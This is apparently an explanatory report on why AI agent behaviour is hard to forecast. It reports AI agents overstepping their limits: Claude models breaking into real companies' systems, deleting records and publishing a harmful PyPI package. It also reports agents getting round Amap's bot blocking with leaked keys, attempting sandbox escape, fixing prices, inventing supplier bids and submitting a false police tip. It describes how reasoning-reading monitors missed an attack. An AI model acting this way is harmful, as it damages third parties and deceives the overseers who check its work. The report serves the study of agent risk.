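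An agent's behaviour can also be highly incoherent without varying much. On the software tasks, the researchers recorded which automated tests each attempt passed. If an agent passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence is p. An agent that improves from passing half the time to passing 90% of the time fails less often, but its failures are harder to anticipate. Its incoherence rises from 50% to 90%, although its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09.

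Averaging several answers reduces the part of a model's error that varies between runs. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. An agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as paying three deposits.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this only for tasks like the ones they used, which had clear right answers and, in their view, no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They acknowledge that consistent errors could dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. They also measured the results of each attempt, not the steps taken, so two attempts that pass the same tests count as identical even if one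 deleted a colleague's files.

### Running a simulated business

Running a business takes months, so an agent's early mistakes have much longer to spread than when it fixes a software fault, which may take an hour. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had agents run a simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the business well in its best run, but its shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. In that run, the agent treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. It looked for a support team that didn't exist and emailed a notice that the business had closed. When the simulation kept charging fees, the agent sent an emergency complaint.

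Both runs used the same model and task. Someone who had seen only the best run would have made a confident and badly wrong forecast of the other. The bad run also shows how a false statement in the working text can mislead an agent for a long time, as the mailing list that o3 invented did in the AI Village.

A later version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a full simulated year and includes suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent. Its main score is the average over five runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average final balance of $11,182, and that it invented bids from suppliers. The balance alone would not have shown that the bids were invented. *AutoVend* (2026), which lists similar tests with supermarkets and online shops, notes that final results reveal little about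 why agents succeed or fail.

Researchers can search the records of runs for particular kinds of action. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, by Andon Labs, the company that runs the test, compared Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in a version where agents compete. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. It also falsely told a supplier that a rival had quoted a lower price, and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12.

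The comparison is uncertain because there were so few runs. If the two models were equally inclined to fix prices, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten. But the runs show that price-fixing was not a fluke for either model. Anthropic confirms that Fable 5 rationalised price-fixing in a business evaluation although it had earlier called the practice unethical, so asking the model for its opinion of price-fixing would have been a poor way to predict whether it would fix prices.

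### Restarting a recorded run

Running a whole task many times shows how often it ends in a certain way, but not which moment decided the result. To find that moment, researchers use resampling, which means restarting the agent many times from a chosen point in a recorded run, sometimes after editing what it has just read.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during what they had been told was an offline security exercise. Anthropic resampled three of the incidents. In one of these, an unreleased research model had stopped its attack by itself after recognising that the target was a real company. Anthropic repeatedly restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten more actions each time. The model backed off in only 5.5% of these continuations.

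| What Anthropic changed before restarting | Continuations in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5% |
| Made the company look fictitious | 0% |
| Started the model's reasoning with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Started it with a statement that the internet was simulated | 0% |
| Started it with a statement that the situation was real | 100% |

Discovering that it was attacking a real company was rarely enough to make the model stop, though someone who had read only the original record might have concluded otherwise. The stop did depend on that discovery, since the model never stopped when the company looked fictitious. Earlier in the original run, the model had wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated, and this mistake was typical. When Anthropic replayed that part of the run, the model made the same mistake 75% of the time.

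The model might still have stopped later. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. A forecaster could then be confident that it would stop eventually, but not about when. If whatever kept it going for ten actions also kept it going for the next ten, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

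The model became far more predictable when Anthropic added an instruction that allowed it to end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed. In the original run, the model had begun to explore more widely after its assigned target shut down. With the new instruction, it gave up within four turns of that point in every continuation.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic restarted the model from just before it committed to a harmful plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise's boundaries in about 45% of continuations, about the same as without the evidence. A forecaster who relied on the model's written reasoning would have wrongly expected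 its behaviour to change. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet completely stopped the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22% of continuations.

Anthropic also tested how strongly a model's own recent actions influence its next one. It reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the restart. The model stopped in 90% of continuations when the reminder came last, 55% after one turn, 45% after two and 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. This experiment is better evidence than the Django example that an agent's working text affects how it pursues a goal, because the researchers changed the text themselves and measured the result.

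The third model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was real but assumed it had permission. In resampled continuations, it went on to interact with the target about 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed a long-established business barely changed the rate, to 67%. A notice on the target system forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and most of those interactions only involved reading pages. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. The best predictor of this model's next step was whether it had evidence about permission.

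These percentages depend on how each experiment was run. The recorded text already contained the model's earlier misbehaviour, which may have made more of it likely. In longer continuations, another Claude model made up the environment's replies, and AI systems classified most of the results. When Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from the same point for a single turn, the model went ahead about 77% of the time, compared with 45% in the five-turn experiment, which counted actions differently.

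Anthropic then tested other models on the same recordings. Claude Opus 5 declined to continue every time from the Mythos 5 recording, about half the time from the Opus 4.7 recording, and almost never from the research model's recording. Someone who had tested it only on the Mythos 5 recording would have greatly overestimated how often it would decline on the research model's.

### Repeating the scenario from the beginning

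A model that inherits another model's half-finished attack is in an unusual position, so Anthropic also built simulated scenarios that models entered from the start. In one, the only solution to a security exercise lay outside its permitted scope. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, and calculated rates from 150 runs. In another scenario, a model could finish ordinary software work only by trying to get out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

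| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 was clearly the worst in the security exercise, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better. But a model's rate in one scenario did not reliably predict its rate in the other. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but took a severely harmful action in a third of the security exercises. In a third scenario, modelled on an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, none of these eight models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried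 it out in 38% of runs.

The 82% doesn't mean that Mythos 5 would behave this way in 82% of real security exercises. An AI auditor ran the simulation and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often real tasks combine an impossible goal with unclear permission. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had also written, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. A model that harms simulated people might behave better with real ones, but only if it can tell the difference, which Mythos 5 had failed to do in the original incident.

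### Whether more capable models vary less

Greater ability makes outcomes vary less on tasks a model has mastered, because an agent that always succeeds always gets the same result. This fits the coding runs, where the stronger Devstral-2 had mixed results on fewer tasks than DeepSWE-preview. It also fits Hägele and colleagues' results for different sizes of Qwen3. As model size increased, the share of errors that were inconsistent fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, although the rise was noisy.

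More capable agents don't seem to repeat their routes more consistently. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that this is because larger models can do a task in more ways. For example, an agent that can find a venue by searching, phoning or asking a colleague has more possible routes than one that can only search. The 15 models they tested were released over about two years, and in that time overall reliability improved moderately in the customer-service test and hardly at all in the more open-ended one.

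A model that behaves better can be harder to predict. In Anthropic's security exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, so a forecaster who always predicted one would have been right 82% of the time. Mythos 5.1 took one in only 33% of runs, which makes it much safer in this scenario, but the best simple forecast, that it won't take one, would have been right only 67% of the time.

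Small numbers of runs make all these comparisons less precise. An agent that succeeds half the time has a one in 16 chance of getting the same result in all five runs, which would make it look consistent. Rare actions are even harder to measure. If an agent never lies to venues in five test bookings, its true rate of lying could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. After 150 honest bookings, that limit falls to 2%. The limit applies to real bookings only if the agent treats real venues the same way as simulated ones.

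## Incidents in which AI agents took unforeseen routes

Researchers who run an agent many times usually count actions they have thought to look for, but an incident can reveal one that nobody had thought of. In 2026, AI agents in three separate sets of tests affected websites, companies and a police department that had no part in the tests. The people in charge had not intended this, and as far as investigators could tell, the agents were only trying to finish their tasks.

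### Questions about zoo entrances

In September and October 2026, a large group of agents on Tencent's cloud platform tried to answer everyday questions about places in China. In *We found a Chinese fleet*, Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026) give the example of which zoo entrance most people navigate to with Amap, Alibaba's map service. The researchers belong to Swarmchasers, a group that searches public websites for traces of AI agents.

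A research team was temporarily testing how well other developers' models browse the web and answer questions, according to a person close to Tencent cited in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *腾讯云上的智能体，被曝“越狱”2600余次探测高德地图* (2026). The report says anyone could look up such answers on Amap's public pages. The team presumably expected the agents to read the answers there or report that they couldn't.

Amap blocks automated visitors. When it blocked the agents, they tried many other ways to get the data. Some had a public security-scanning service open the map pages for them. Some wrote programs meant to get past Amap's checks, used access keys that other people had left exposed online, or contacted Alibaba servers not meant for the public. Others used services that read or translate web pages.

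Swarmchasers recorded 2,818 attempts between 28 September and 8 October. The most questionable methods were rare. Seven scan records contained access keys and 57 involved the non-public servers. Attempts to deal with the blocking were much more common. Of 426 programs the researchers analysed, about 190 referred to Alibaba's bot-detection software.

Most of the agents' attempts returned anti-bot pages, login screens or nothing, according to *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). Swarmchasers found no evidence that the agents got past Amap's main protections. However, one set of exposed keys returned real location data, and one agent found the figures for Chengdu Zoo in a stored copy of a page, one of the more conventional methods the agents tried.

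Swarmchasers found the agents through the scanning service's public records and traced them to Tencent's cloud. It published a preliminary report on 4 October, while the agents were still running, and then noticed a message suggesting that they had read it. The researchers added text to the report, invisible to human readers, that offered to fetch data for agents. On 7 October they asked an agent that had taken up the offer which model it was and whether it was communicating with others. Seven minutes later, it replied only that it was an automated research agent checking a harmless public fact. It later thanked them, reported that its task was complete, and refused to describe its network "for security reasons".

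The investigation had therefore become part of the agents' environment, as Ofria's test had for the self-copying programs. The agents' behavior after 4 October is weaker evidence of how they would have behaved if nobody had written about them.

In a public reply on 16 October, Tencent confirmed that agents it used to evaluate third-party models had browsed in ways it did not intend, but denied that its own Hunyuan models were responsible. Its review found no deliberate targeting and no coordination between agents, and the company promised tighter network controls and monitoring. Eicher and colleagues had concluded that the agents' computing environment was consistent with Hunyuan's infrastructure. Both accounts can be true, since a company can run another company's models on its own infrastructure.

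Nobody outside Tencent has established which models these were. Some of the agents called themselves Claude, but the researchers think those agents were probably mistaken. The researchers also couldn't determine whether any agent read a result or finished its task. One agent reported that it had finished, but as with the flight booking, the report doesn't prove that it did.

The most important missing number for predicting the next such test is how many agents gave up when Amap blocked them. The 2,818 attempts could have come from a few very persistent agents or from many that each tried once or twice.

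### A false tip to the police

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Haiku 4.5 the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". The model had to think of something a person might do on each page and then do it.

Anthropic expected some of these tasks to be risky and wrote instructions to prevent the obvious harms. The model was never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

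On 18 July, the process took the model to a page about an unsolved homicide, with a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the perpetrator. It asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant.

The notification about the tip went to spam, and the tip never reached the centre that would have checked it. The police found no sign of a breach of their systems. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), they credited their own safeguards with limiting the impact, but said this did not make it less serious for an AI system to pose as a person with knowledge of a killing.

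Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Neither the company nor the police knew about it until then, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic shut down the testing process and added a validation step for future tests. It told the police on 7 October, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

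Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) places the tip in one of four categories of unintended action. In the other three, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic writes that the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact". The tip's small impact was partly luck. The model could have behaved in exactly the same way and the tip could have reached an investigator, who might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist.

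Nobody could have predicted that the model would visit this page, because the process chose pages at random. But this kind of step was foreseeable, since many web pages contain forms and filling one in is an obvious example task. An agent that knows nothing about a killing can't honestly complete a form that asks for information about it, so it must either leave the form alone or make something up.

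Over many runs, an agent is likely to reach even a rare kind of web page. Suppose that one page in 10,000 has a form on which an invented answer could do serious harm. An agent that visits 20,000 random pages then has about an 86% chance of reaching one. A tester can therefore be fairly confident that the agent will reach a dangerous form, but can't predict which one.

### Security exercises on the real internet

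The Claude models that attacked real computer systems were taking part in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and must break into a target machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The four incidents included seven runs, because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four of them. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Anthropic expected the attacks to stay inside a simulation. It told the models they had no internet access and ran them without the safeguards of its released products, as is usual when testing hacking ability. But Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that the exercises were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built them. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models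 were allowed to attack.

When Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, it found a real company with the same name. It attacked that company's website, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model also couldn't reach its target. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application, then stopped after it identified the system as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

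Claude Mythos 5 took the most roundabout route. It decided to publish a harmful software package on PyPI, a public library of Python programs, and needed an account to do so. The account required an email address, and registering one required a phone number, so it first looked for money to pay for a number. When that failed, it found a free alternative. Someone watching only the middle of this run would have seen an agent looking for money, which has no obvious connection with a hacking exercise. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of step, but not when it will occur or what the money will be for.

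The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The model used login details from that system to enter the company's database.

Anthropic looked for incidents like these only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached Hugging Face's systems during a test. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 runs and announced three incidents on 30 July. Two of the affected organisations had not detected the activity. In August, while collecting records for the evaluation group METR, Anthropic realised that its search had missed a set of runs with internet access. These runs included the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January, three months before the earliest incident announced in July.

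Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic based this on the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly described the internet as a simulation. By September, it had concluded that this reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed the task to continue, and that it should not have used it to make such strong claims about Claude's beliefs.

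Part of the evidence came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the original run without the preceding text. The copies were much more likely than the model in the original run to take the results as signs of a real system. In several places, Mythos 5 had also responded to such signs by noting that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real. Restarting the recorded runs with altered evidence supported the same conclusion.

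The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the models were simply mistaken about where they were, better information should have been enough to prevent the attacks. If they interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured continuing, better information will sometimes change what they write without changing what they do.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide its actions. The models were therefore pursuing the goal the testers had specified, but knowing that goal did not help the testers predict the routes the models took. METR has agreed to investigate independently, which matters because most information about these incidents comes from Anthropic, which made the models.

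### How incidents come to light

People usually hear about an agent's route because it was surprising or harmful. Suppose agents book a million venues and take a shocking route in 100 cases, and journalists report only ten of those 100. Someone who relied on the news would know only of shocking routes, although they occur in one booking in 10,000. Incident reports can show that an agent is able to do something, but not how often agents do it.

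The number of known incidents is also too low, because many go unnoticed. The police did not notice the false tip, and most of the companies that Anthropic first contacted had not noticed that an AI system had broken in. Swarmchasers could trace the agents at Tencent because the agents used a scanning service that publishes its records. An agent that found a private way around Amap's block, or gave up at once, would have left no such trace.

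One disclosure often leads people to search for others, as when OpenAI's prompted Anthropic's review. In early September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used a wiki to exchange answers to a timed test. Within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), the researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was sharing more sites, found by having his own AI agent search for the odd names and repeated phrases that the agents used. Swarmchasers, a group he belongs to, has since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

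A rise in reported incidents during late 2026 could reflect more searching for incidents, more agents or worse behaviour. Eicher and colleagues predict that operators will find it increasingly hard to restrain their models if capabilities keep advancing. They may be right, but one group of agents running on unidentified models isn't enough to show a trend. Incident counts are also a poor way to compare companies, because a company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither.

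Press reports introduce further errors. An AFP story about the false tip, published in The Straits Times, lists the White House among the organisations affected by Claude's unintended actions. But Anthropic wrote that some cases involved government agencies' websites and that it had briefed the White House about them.

### Counting the runs without an incident

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of what its models read, wrote and did, from sources such as training, security research and many kinds of test. It first filtered these transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

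The apparent rate of serious incidents depends heavily on which transcripts we count. We calculated the rates below from Anthropic's figures, counting each of the seven runs as one transcript. The July review did not include the Opus 4.6 run.

| Transcripts counted | Number | Runs in the serious incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security tests in the July review | 141,000 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
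| Transcripts flagged in the wider search | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wider search | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The highest of these rates is nearly 3,000 times the lowest. The figure of one in 69 million offers little reassurance, because about 98% of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, and an agent without it could hardly have attacked an outside company. The most useful rate for a forecaster would cover only runs in which the model had internet access by mistake, instructions to attack something, and no legitimate way to finish. That group must be much smaller than 141,000, so the rate within it must be higher than one in 23,500, perhaps far higher.

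The number of incidents the search missed is also uncertain. Finding all four known incidents is a good sign, but a search that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. Anthropic had already found these four in earlier searches, so they may be easier to find than most. A model's reasoning can also mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic tested a newer set of monitors that read models' reasoning and concluded that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claims about a simulation led them to conclude that nobody was at risk.

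The search focused on severe cases involving the internet, so it does not provide a count of all unforeseen routes. On 9 September, Anthropic reported that the search had found nothing else as serious as the attacks. Nearly three weeks later, it discovered the false tip from July. Anthropic considers the tip much less severe than the attacks, so the two findings don't contradict each other, but someone who read the September result might have wrongly concluded that the company's records contained no more surprises.

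### Careless set-up, loose instructions or unpredictable agents

People can blame these incidents on the set-up, the instructions or the agents, and each explanation implies a different forecast. If careless set-up caused them, they should stop once engineers isolate the tests properly. If loose instructions caused them, better wording should prevent more of them. If the cause is how the agents pursue goals, people should expect new surprises wherever agents have freedom to choose how they act.

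The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the attacks on the set-up, saying the models were told they were offline and believed it. Anthropic agrees that the attacks would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet. The set-up explains why the attacks reached real companies, but not why the models took such different routes, or why the research model stopped when it recognised a real system while Opus 4.7 continued. The article also takes the models at their word that they believed they were offline, which Anthropic no longer does.

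Set-up errors don't always lead to harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reports that a check of recent internal tests found models had used various faults in their closed environments, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems. Isolation would not have solved the problem in the map questions or the tasks on random web pages, because the agents needed the live web to do them.

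The best explanation for the false tip is that the agent's instructions were loose. A rule against submitting forms would probably have prevented it, but library search boxes and restaurant booking pages are also forms, so an agent that obeyed the rule could do very little. A narrower rule against sending false information to the police would have required someone to foresee that the agent might do so.

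Anthropic accepts that clearer statements of the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network might have prevented some of the failures described in its October report, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). It adds that people give agents vague tasks every day. Clear instructions don't work equally well on every model. In Anthropic's experiments, a direct note from the operator stopped Opus 4.7, but stating the permitted scope usually failed to restrain Mythos 5.

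The agents themselves contributed mostly a habit that Anthropic calls persistence. When an agent can't finish a task in the way it was given, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping. The agents that Amap blocked did this, as did the models that couldn't reach their fictional targets and the agents in most of the cases in the October report. By late September, when the agents at Tencent began their work, disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic had already given people good reason to predict this behavior, though only in general terms.

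Some details of the routes also recurred. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs, so it did not choose that target by chance. Many of the agents at Tencent used the same scanning service, although neither Tencent nor Swarmchasers found any sign that they were coordinating. Eicher and colleagues attribute the similarity to shared goals and probably a shared design. The agents also seem to have received some of the same inputs, which could have led them to the same tools. Once investigators had seen a few of these routes, they could recognise others, but recognising a route is much easier than predicting the first one.

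Agents that stop at an obstacle rarely cause incidents, so we can't infer from these cases that most blocked agents persist. Persistence also doesn't explain every incident. Haiku 4.5 faced no obstacle when it reached the police form, and it could have chosen a harmless task on the same page, such as summarising the case. The other incidents might have taught someone to expect workarounds from blocked agents, but not to expect a false witness.

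## How the effects of single actions spread at scale

If a detective had read Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip, the tip's effects would have depended on what the detective did, and then on how witnesses, relatives and journalists responded. A small action can have large consequences when it reaches many people or machines. To predict those consequences, a forecaster has to predict how the people and machines will respond as well as what the agent will do.

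### Four ways for an effect to grow

Suppose 1,000 office managers in one city use agents that each ask 30 venues for a quote. The venues receive 30,000 enquiries, of which only 1,000 can lead to a booking. Some venues may start charging for quotes, others may ignore emails that look automated, and a few may set up agents of their own to reply. A forecaster can't learn which of these will happen by studying the booking agent, because the venues' managers will decide how to respond.

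These reactions can feed back into the behaviour that caused them. If fewer venues reply, each agent may write to more of them, which gives the venues even more reason to ignore enquiries. Suppose each enquiry leads to r further enquiries on average, and each of those leads to r more. If r is between 0 and 1, one enquiry eventually produces a total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

The total is 2 if r is 0.5, and 10 if r is 0.9. If a forecaster knows only that r is between 0.85 and 0.95, the total could be anywhere from about 7 to 20. If r is 1 or more, the number of enquiries keeps growing until something stops it, such as venues closing their inboxes.

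Many copies of one system may also act alike. Suppose 10,000 agents each send an enquiry to one of 100 equally good venues. If they choose independently and at random, a particular venue will get between 80 and 120 enquiries about 95% of the time. If they all run on the same model and it has a slight bias toward one venue's website, that venue may get nearly all 10,000. Human assistants have biases too, but these differ from person to person.

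An effect can spread through a tightly linked system faster than anyone can stop it. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied accidents in nuclear power stations, chemical plants and other hazardous systems, and argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are tightly coupled and whose parts interact in ways operators can't anticipate. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly causes the next because there is no spare time, alternative supplier or other slack. A venue booking is usually loosely coupled, since a manager who notices a mistaken deposit on Monday can cancel it before Friday. But if the deposit automatically triggers non-refundable orders to a caterer and a coach company, the manager may not notice until the money has been spent.

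Other researchers have objected that some complex, tightly coupled systems, such as air traffic control, run for years with very few accidents. Perrow's argument is therefore more useful for identifying where a small error could spread than for predicting when one will.

### Hit songs in eight separate worlds

People normally see only one course of events, so they can't tell whether feedback made the result unpredictable or whether the same result would have happened anyway. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) solved this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by creating several courses of events at once.

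Researchers set up a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a website for teenagers. Participants chose songs to hear, rated them, and could then download them. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, all starting at zero.

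For each song i, they measured unpredictability as

uᵢ = the average of |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ| over all pairs of worlds j and k

Here mᵢⱼ is the song's share of all downloads in world j. If a song got 10% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another, the difference for that pair, 8 percentage points, would be one of the values averaged. For comparison, the researchers repeatedly split at random into two groups the participants who had chosen independently.

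A song's share varied more across the eight worlds than across the groups of independent participants. It varied even more in a second experiment, where the website listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among independent participants. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Because every world had the same songs and the researchers had assigned participants at random, knowing more about the songs or the participants could not have made these differences predictable.

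A simple model shows how following the crowd can produce this result. Two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of downloads so far. The shares eventually settle, but every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If 10,000 listeners chose independently instead, each song's share would almost certainly end up close to 50%. In the first case, waiting helps a forecaster, who can usually predict the final share to within about ten percentage points after watching 100 listeners.

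The participants followed the crowd less closely than the listeners in this model, since quality still mattered. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertising and reviews, but they did not test this. They also noted that hits seem predictable in retrospect. Someone who saw only one world would see people agree on which songs were good, but would not know that people in another world had agreed on different ones.

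### Conventions among language models

Language models can influence one another in a similar way. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) created populations of 24 copies of a model and repeatedly paired two at random. Each copy had to pick one of ten letters without knowing its partner's choice. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see only its own last five rounds and wasn't told about the larger group.

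The researchers tested four models, and with each one, the whole population came to use a single letter. They then reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. Copies with no memory of earlier rounds chose each letter about half the time, but the populations mostly settled on M.

After a population had agreed on a letter, the researchers introduced committed agents that always chose the other one. The table shows how many committed agents were needed to change the whole population's choice.

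| Model | Runs that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 of 40 | 1 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 36 of 40 | 11 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

The preference for M came from the models' reactions to one another. Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in its first round, 48.7% in its second and 56.3% in its third. By the third round, some copies had failed to match twice. Those that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, returned to M 85% of the time, while those with the opposite experience returned to Q only 45% of the time. M therefore produced slightly more matches, and each match on M made both partners more likely to choose it again. A forecast based on the second round would have favored Q and been wrong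 in all 40 runs.

Llama 3 populations that had agreed on Q stayed with it for as long as the researchers left them alone, and so did populations that had agreed on M. An observer could not have seen from this that one committed agent was enough to overturn Q, while overturning M took six. The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a split of 26 to 14, is less certain, because a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time.

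Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models might be repeating what they had learned from published research on such games. They described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and said that players should repeat a successful choice. They also argued that the experiment's rules for updating the agents' choices made agreement unsurprising.

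Flint Ashery and colleagues' *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that the models played as if they faced a single opponent. If every copy had stuck with its first successful letter, different pairs would have kept different letters and the population would never have agreed. A memorised script also wouldn't explain why a few committed agents could overturn an agreement. The objection therefore weakens the claim that agreement arose spontaneously, but it doesn't explain which letter won or how easily it could be overturned. Those are the results that matter for forecasting, and the researchers could find them only by running whole populations.

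### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell rapidly, briefly erasing about $1 trillion in market value (CNNMoney, 2010). The official investigation traced the fall to a sale by one large fund, which news reports identified as Waddell & Reed.

To protect itself against falling share prices, the fund used a program, much simpler than an AI agent, to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. The whole order was only about 1.3% of the E-minis traded that day.

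Two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published their findings that September, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects them. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the main figures. The program started selling at 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already volatile and buyers were becoming scarce. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, were among the first to buy the contracts. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. By 2:45:28, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and standing orders to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

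The program's rule allowed feedback because it tied sales to trading volume. The program sold an average of about 2,700 contracts a minute, 9% of the 30,000 traded. If nervous traders start passing contracts back and forth and the volume doubles to 60,000 a minute, the program will double its own sales to 5,400, even though nobody new wants to hold the contracts.

At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then began to rise. But the disruption had already spread to individual shares. Many small investors had standing instructions to sell if a price fell, so falling prices produced more sales. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51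 a minute later. By 3:08, most prices had largely recovered.

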